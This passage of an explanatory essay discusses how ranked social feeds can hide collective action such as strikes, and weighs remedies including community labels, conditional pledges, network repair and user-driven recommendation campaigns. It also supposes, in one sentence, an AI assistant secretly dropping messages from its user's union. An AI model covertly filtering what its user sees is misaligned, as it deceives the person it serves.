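AI also makes platforms easier to inspect. Mick says he reads every release of X's code with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The December release changed 211 files and added 15,000 lines, too much for most volunteers to check by hand. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Musk promised monthly releases in January 2026, so regular checks are worth automating. The same approach could help users compare feeds they have donated, though it can't recover instructions or records that a platform keeps private.

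A group that uses AI agents to collect pledges could lose its account if the agents work so quickly that they look like a botnet. Meta blamed the No Kings suspension on the speed of a tool based on Claude.

People can also organise in group chats, as the Italian protesters did, where no ranking system decides who sees what. AI curation doesn't change this unless people start letting assistants read their group chats instead of reading the messages themselves.

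Companies have commercial reasons not to suppress their users. A popular protest attracts views, and platforms earn advertising money from views. Muse and Dots compete, so a customer who discovered that her agent was dropping messages from her union could switch to the other. Meta apologised for the No Kings suspension, which suggests it thought appearing to take sides would hurt the company.

But these incentives work only if users find out, and most participants in the experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues didn't notice that an extension was reordering their feeds. Governments can also make suppression the less risky choice for a company, as India's did when it threatened to end Meta's protection from liability. A company under such pressure has the most to gain from limits its users can't see.

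## What keeps people able to find one another?

A ranked feed can keep people from learning who else is willing to act, and from knowing that those others have learned this too. Remedies for hidden suppression have to restore this knowledge. Some depend on the platform changing its design. Others let people organise without its help or act together to change what it shows.

### Showing people what others have seen

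A platform could restore a public signal by showing everyone in a group the same posts in the same order, or by telling each reader how many members have seen a post. The count is most useful in a small group like the ten warehouse workers, but they would have to trust the platform's count. Some might not open the post if they suspected that a manager could find out who had.

Another danger is that a common feed for a whole country would give whoever chose it the advantage that state television gives a ruler. In the regime-change game, a weak regime survived when a shared signal made it look strong.

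Weyl and colleagues propose keeping feeds personal but labelling each post with the community it matters to. Software would identify communities from follows, group memberships and likes, then assess whether a post has support across a community's main internal divisions or only on one side. A post with broad support might be labelled "Americans agree on". A contested one might be labelled "Americans are debating" and link to the leading posts on each side. A post with broad support among Republicans that is contested in the country as a whole would carry labels showing both.

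Audrey Tang, a co-author of the proposal, describes two mistakes that such labels could correct. People take a post popular in their own circle for a wider consensus, and people with moderate views don't realise how many others share them.

The ranking would change too. Within each community, a post's score would be the interest it attracts multiplied by the greater of its support across divisions and its strength as an example of one side. That score would count in Rosa's feed in proportion to her attachment to the community and to a weight that the community chooses and pays for.

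Suppose Rosa is equally attached to her workplace and to her football club's supporters. A strike call at work and a post about the club's new stadium each have an interest of 0.9 and a support of 0.8, so each scores 0.72. If these are the only two posts and both communities have the same weight, each post gets half of Rosa's attention. If the club pays to triple its weight, the strike call's share falls to 25%.

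Weyl and colleagues expect equally attached members to see a post with similar prominence, so that each can assume the others have seen it. Ana may be just as attached to the workplace as Rosa, but if her other community is a chess club that pays nothing extra, the strike call still gets half of her attention. Rosa can't tell how prominent the call is in Ana's feed without knowing what else competes for space there.

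Each community would also need an administrator to pay its bills. For a city or a country, Weyl and colleagues suggest the government's communications office. That would let a government pay for more prominence in its citizens' feeds, although the software would still decide which posts have broad support. A leaderless protest movement, such as #MeToo, would be listed in a register until somebody claimed it. Members could vote to replace an administrator. The platform would have a reason to help new groups organise, since they might become paying customers.

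Weyl and colleagues don't prove that their design would work, and they suggest starting with trials that test whether labels correct people's misjudgments of one another. The nearest evidence comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a six-month experiment around the 2024 election. It used a browser extension to compare normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds with five alternatives among 9,386 Americans. One alternative replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.

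Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on how much people thought others supported political violence, the outcome closest to knowledge of other people's views. But the experiment changed what scattered individuals saw without telling them who else was seeing it, so it didn't test the labels.

### Pledges that bind only when enough people sign

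People can also agree in advance to act only if enough others will. Suppose one employee has publicly signed a letter criticising her employer, and four colleagues agree with it. Counting their own names, they will sign only if the letter has at least two, three, five and five names respectively. The first two colleagues sign in turn, bringing the total to three. The other two don't, because either would be only the fourth name. All five would be content to appear together, so an advance agreement could get them all to sign.

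This example comes from Cashman's *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026). Asking the last two to sign at noon wouldn't solve the problem, since one might sign without the other. Under Cashman's contract, an administrator collects their signatures privately and publishes both at once or neither. If both are published, a sixth colleague who needs six names can sign openly.

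The administrator can also handle signers who need different numbers of names. She starts with everyone who has signed, removes anyone who needs more names than the list has, and repeats this until nobody else has to go. Suppose the four colleagues and a fifth, who needs eight names, all sign in private. The letter would have six names, so the administrator removes the fifth colleague, who stays anonymous. The remaining five names are enough for everyone still on the list.

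All this depends on people trusting the count. The administrator has to check that each signature comes from a real employee, keep the list secret and publish only when the condition is met. A lawyer could do this, and so could cryptographic software that checks the total without letting any single person read the list. A fake contract could expose the people who sign it. Suppose Rosa would gain 1 from a successful letter and lose 9 if her employer obtained her name. Even if she is certain that enough people will sign, she should sign only if she is at least 90% sure the contract is genuine. If she thinks a genuine contract has an even chance of reaching its target, she needs to be about 95% sure.

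A public call to strike on a given day avoids this risk because there is no list to leak, but people may not turn up. If each of Rosa's nine colleagues has a 90% chance of following through, there is about a 5% chance that fewer than seven will. In a workplace of 100 that needs 80 strikers, the risk of falling short is below 1 in 1,000. Large groups with a comfortable surplus of supporters may therefore not need a contract. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a threat from the employer that morning could make many of them back out at once.

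Cashman's companion paper, *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026), compares the contract with speaking openly in a global game, and the contract's gain is modest. In the paper's main example, conditions range from 0 to 1 and the contract publishes once 60% of the population has signed. People speak openly when conditions are above 0.643 and sign the contract when they are above 0.618. Between those values, the contract raises participation from a committed core of about 48% of the population to about 70%. Outside that range, it doesn't change who takes part.

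The contract in this model needs a committed core large enough to reach the target on its own in good conditions. Without one, people who expect nobody else to sign won't sign either, even if they would lose very little by signing. The target must also allow for infiltrators who sign and then publicly recant. If eight names are enough to protect everyone and two signers might recant, the contract should require ten.

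*Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions* (Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) suggests that people can become willing to express an unpopular view if their names are revealed only when enough others agree. In the experiment, 298 students at the University of California, Berkeley voted on whether transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's college sports. Most students thought voting against was the less socially acceptable choice. Some voted anonymously, some voted publicly, and others chose what share of voters had to agree with them before their own vote appeared beside their name.

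| Share of students who | Anonymous vote | Public vote | Vote published only if enough agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Voted for the less acceptable option | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Had their vote published by name | 0% | 62.9% | 33.3% |

Conditional publicity produced almost the same votes as anonymity, while public voting reversed the result. But students who chose the less acceptable option usually wanted many others to agree before their votes were published. Half of them required agreement from at least 75% of voters, and only 30% of those who chose that option had their votes published. These students risked disapproval, and some might have required even more agreement if their jobs had been at stake.

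A strike is harder to arrange this way than a letter because nobody can make people who pledge to strike keep their word. Cashman points out that publishing a signed statement completes the act, whereas someone who has pledged to strike still has to stay away from work. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The General Strike US* (2025) describes a campaign for 11 million Americans, about 3.5% of the population, to sign cards committing them to act once that many have signed. MoveOn's *American National General Strike* sets the figure at two million.

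Some US states have passed laws agreeing to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives this agreement as an example of a conditional commitment. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement for countries' climate pledges.

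People have to see a pledge before they can sign it, and a ranking system that can bury a strike call can also bury the pledge. Pledges therefore work best for groups that already have another way to reach their members, such as a staff mailing list.

### Repairing the network

Someone who controls the links could remove a majority illusion instead of creating one. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Cleo want to strike but see only Dan and Eve, who don't. Linking Ana, Ben and Cleo to one another is enough to remove the illusion. Each of them then sees two colleagues who want to strike and two who don't, and knows that three people, counting themselves, are willing.

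In *Eliminating Majority Illusion is Easy*, Dippel, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) prove that a computer can always find, in a reasonable time even for large networks, the smallest set of link changes that removes every majority illusion. In one example, everyone in a small network is under the illusion. The operator can remove it by adding 11 links, removing all 12 existing links, or adding three and removing three.

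However, the cure only ensures that nobody sees a majority for the wrong side, so a worker could still see an even split when 80% of her colleagues want to strike. Dippel and colleagues also show that guaranteeing everyone a chosen minimum share of contacts from one side is much harder. Under the usual assumption about what computers can do quickly, no fast method works for every network unless that share is zero, one-third, one-half, two-thirds or one.

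The method could hurt a group that doesn't need a majority. When the operator may both add and cut links, there is always a best solution that adds links only within the majority and cuts them only within the minority. Suppose four of the ten warehouse workers want to refuse overtime, and three refusals would be enough to stop it. If those four mostly see one another, they are under a majority illusion, and the method may cut the links between them.

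The operator would also need a map of the whole network and everyone's opinions, the same information someone would need to suppress a movement. If people hide their opinions, the map will be wrong, and so will any repair based on it. A more cautious approach is to suggest new contacts and let people decide, but they may ignore the suggestions. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment on followers of misinformation in which nudges didn't change whom they followed.

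### Leaving, or choosing another feed

People can also avoid a ranking system they don't trust. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users pick feeds that other people have designed, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms in the EU to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. These options limit any one operator's control. But if ten workers choose ten different feeds, none of them knows what the others have seen. They would have to agree on one feed and know that everyone was using it, which itself requires coordination.

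Switching to another service has the same difficulty. If each of Rosa's nine colleagues has a 50% chance of moving to a new app, she has only a 9% chance of finding at least seven of them there. Russian cities where users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protesters, although the split may not have been the cause. Rosa and her colleagues could again use a conditional pledge and all move once eight had agreed.

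Interoperability, which lets people on different services follow and message one another, would make the choice of app matter less. Mastodon already works this way, as a network of separately run servers that exchange posts. But each server can block others, and an app that receives a post from elsewhere can still rank it low. Weyl and colleagues think their labels would be much harder to introduce on such networks because many servers would have to cooperate.

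Group chats and face-to-face meetings give people a clearer idea of who has heard what, but they mostly reach people who already have some connection. Unions and community groups can reach more people. *Strategy and Leverage—Not Vibes—Are What We Need Now* (Jaffe, 2026) describes how they coordinated a general strike of thousands of workers in Minnesota on 23 January 2026, after a federal agent killed Renée Good during an immigration operation. Social media may have helped, but a union can call its members whether or not a platform shows them its posts.

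### Pushing a post back into view

Users who stay on a platform can try to change its recommendations by responding to posts they think it is hiding. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports an online survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what others saw.

Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that predicts each user's tastes from those of similar users. It has limited information, so it keeps the strongest patterns in people's responses and drops the rest. If most people like popular books and a few like niche ones, it may drop the niche pattern and recommend popular books to everyone. Some fans of popular books can correct this by also rating a niche book highly. They have to do it enough for the recommender to keep the niche pattern, but not so much that it classifies them as fans of niche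 books and gives them worse recommendations.

The researchers also trained a recommender on data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They simulated a campaign in which 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books also added one of ten niche books to their shelves and responded to earlier books by the same authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A platform can gain from such a campaign, because its recommendations improve and people use it more.

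This tactic works better against accidental suppression than against deliberate suppression. The modelled recommender hides niche books only because it has learned too little about them, but an operator who wanted to hide a strike call could ignore the extra likes or treat them as spam. The tactic also needs many willing people who already know which posts to support, so it is more useful for spreading a movement than for starting one.

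Fans of pop stars run such campaigns on a large scale. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a two-year study of 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, who direct large numbers of ordinary fans to promote topics and replay videos. Platforms have responded by changing their rules. In December 2020, Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list after fans had repeatedly filled the main one. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays.

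Fans can also turn their organisation to other causes. Supporters of the band BTS raised more than a million dollars for Black Lives Matter in 2020. But Xiao and colleagues warn that fan campaigns can crowd out public issues. The campaigns also make trending lists less reliable, since readers can't tell whether a topic is there because many people care about it or because a few organisers told fans to promote it.

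### When limits are justified

All of these remedies would also help a mob. Granovetter's standard example of a cascade is a riot, and in Chwe's model a clique can plan an attack as easily as a strike. A private pledge could bring together people who want to harass a colleague, each safer because the others are taking part. After the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook had good reason to slow groups that might organise another one. Some limits on who can find whom are therefore defensible, even though they use the same tools as suppression.

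One place to draw the line is between violence and peaceful action. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states rather than companies, protects peaceful assembly. It allows states to restrict speech only through law and only when necessary for aims such as public order or the rights of others. The Santa Clara Principles, first published by civil-society groups and academics in 2018, call on companies to report how much content they remove, tell users why their content was removed, and let them appeal.

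If TikTok had published its rules, the public would have known about its "visible to self" label before it leaked. Platforms can reasonably keep some details secret so that spammers can't exploit them, but they don't need to hide which categories of post they limit. Telling an author that her post is limited lets her contest the decision, but if platforms tell only her, her readers won't know they are missing something.

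Appeals have to be decided quickly, because one that succeeds on Friday is no use for a strike called for Thursday. On the day of the No Kings protests, the organisers regained access to their Instagram account only after about four hours.

Rules that treat all causes alike can still suppress collective action. China's censors were close to neutral in this sense, because they removed posts about collective action whether the posts supported or opposed the government. Meta's limits on political content also applied to every side, but they probably hurt new movements more than well-known politicians. A fairer rule would restrict conduct, such as threatening people or planning an assault, rather than politics or organising in general.

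These safeguards work only if someone outside the company can check them. That reviewer would need the records that a link-level audit uses, with strict privacy rules because a map of everyone's contacts is dangerous if misused. The reviewer would also need to be independent of the government, which may want the limits more than the company does. Emergency limits could expire after a few days unless the reviewer approved an extension, and the platform could then publish what it had limited and for how long.
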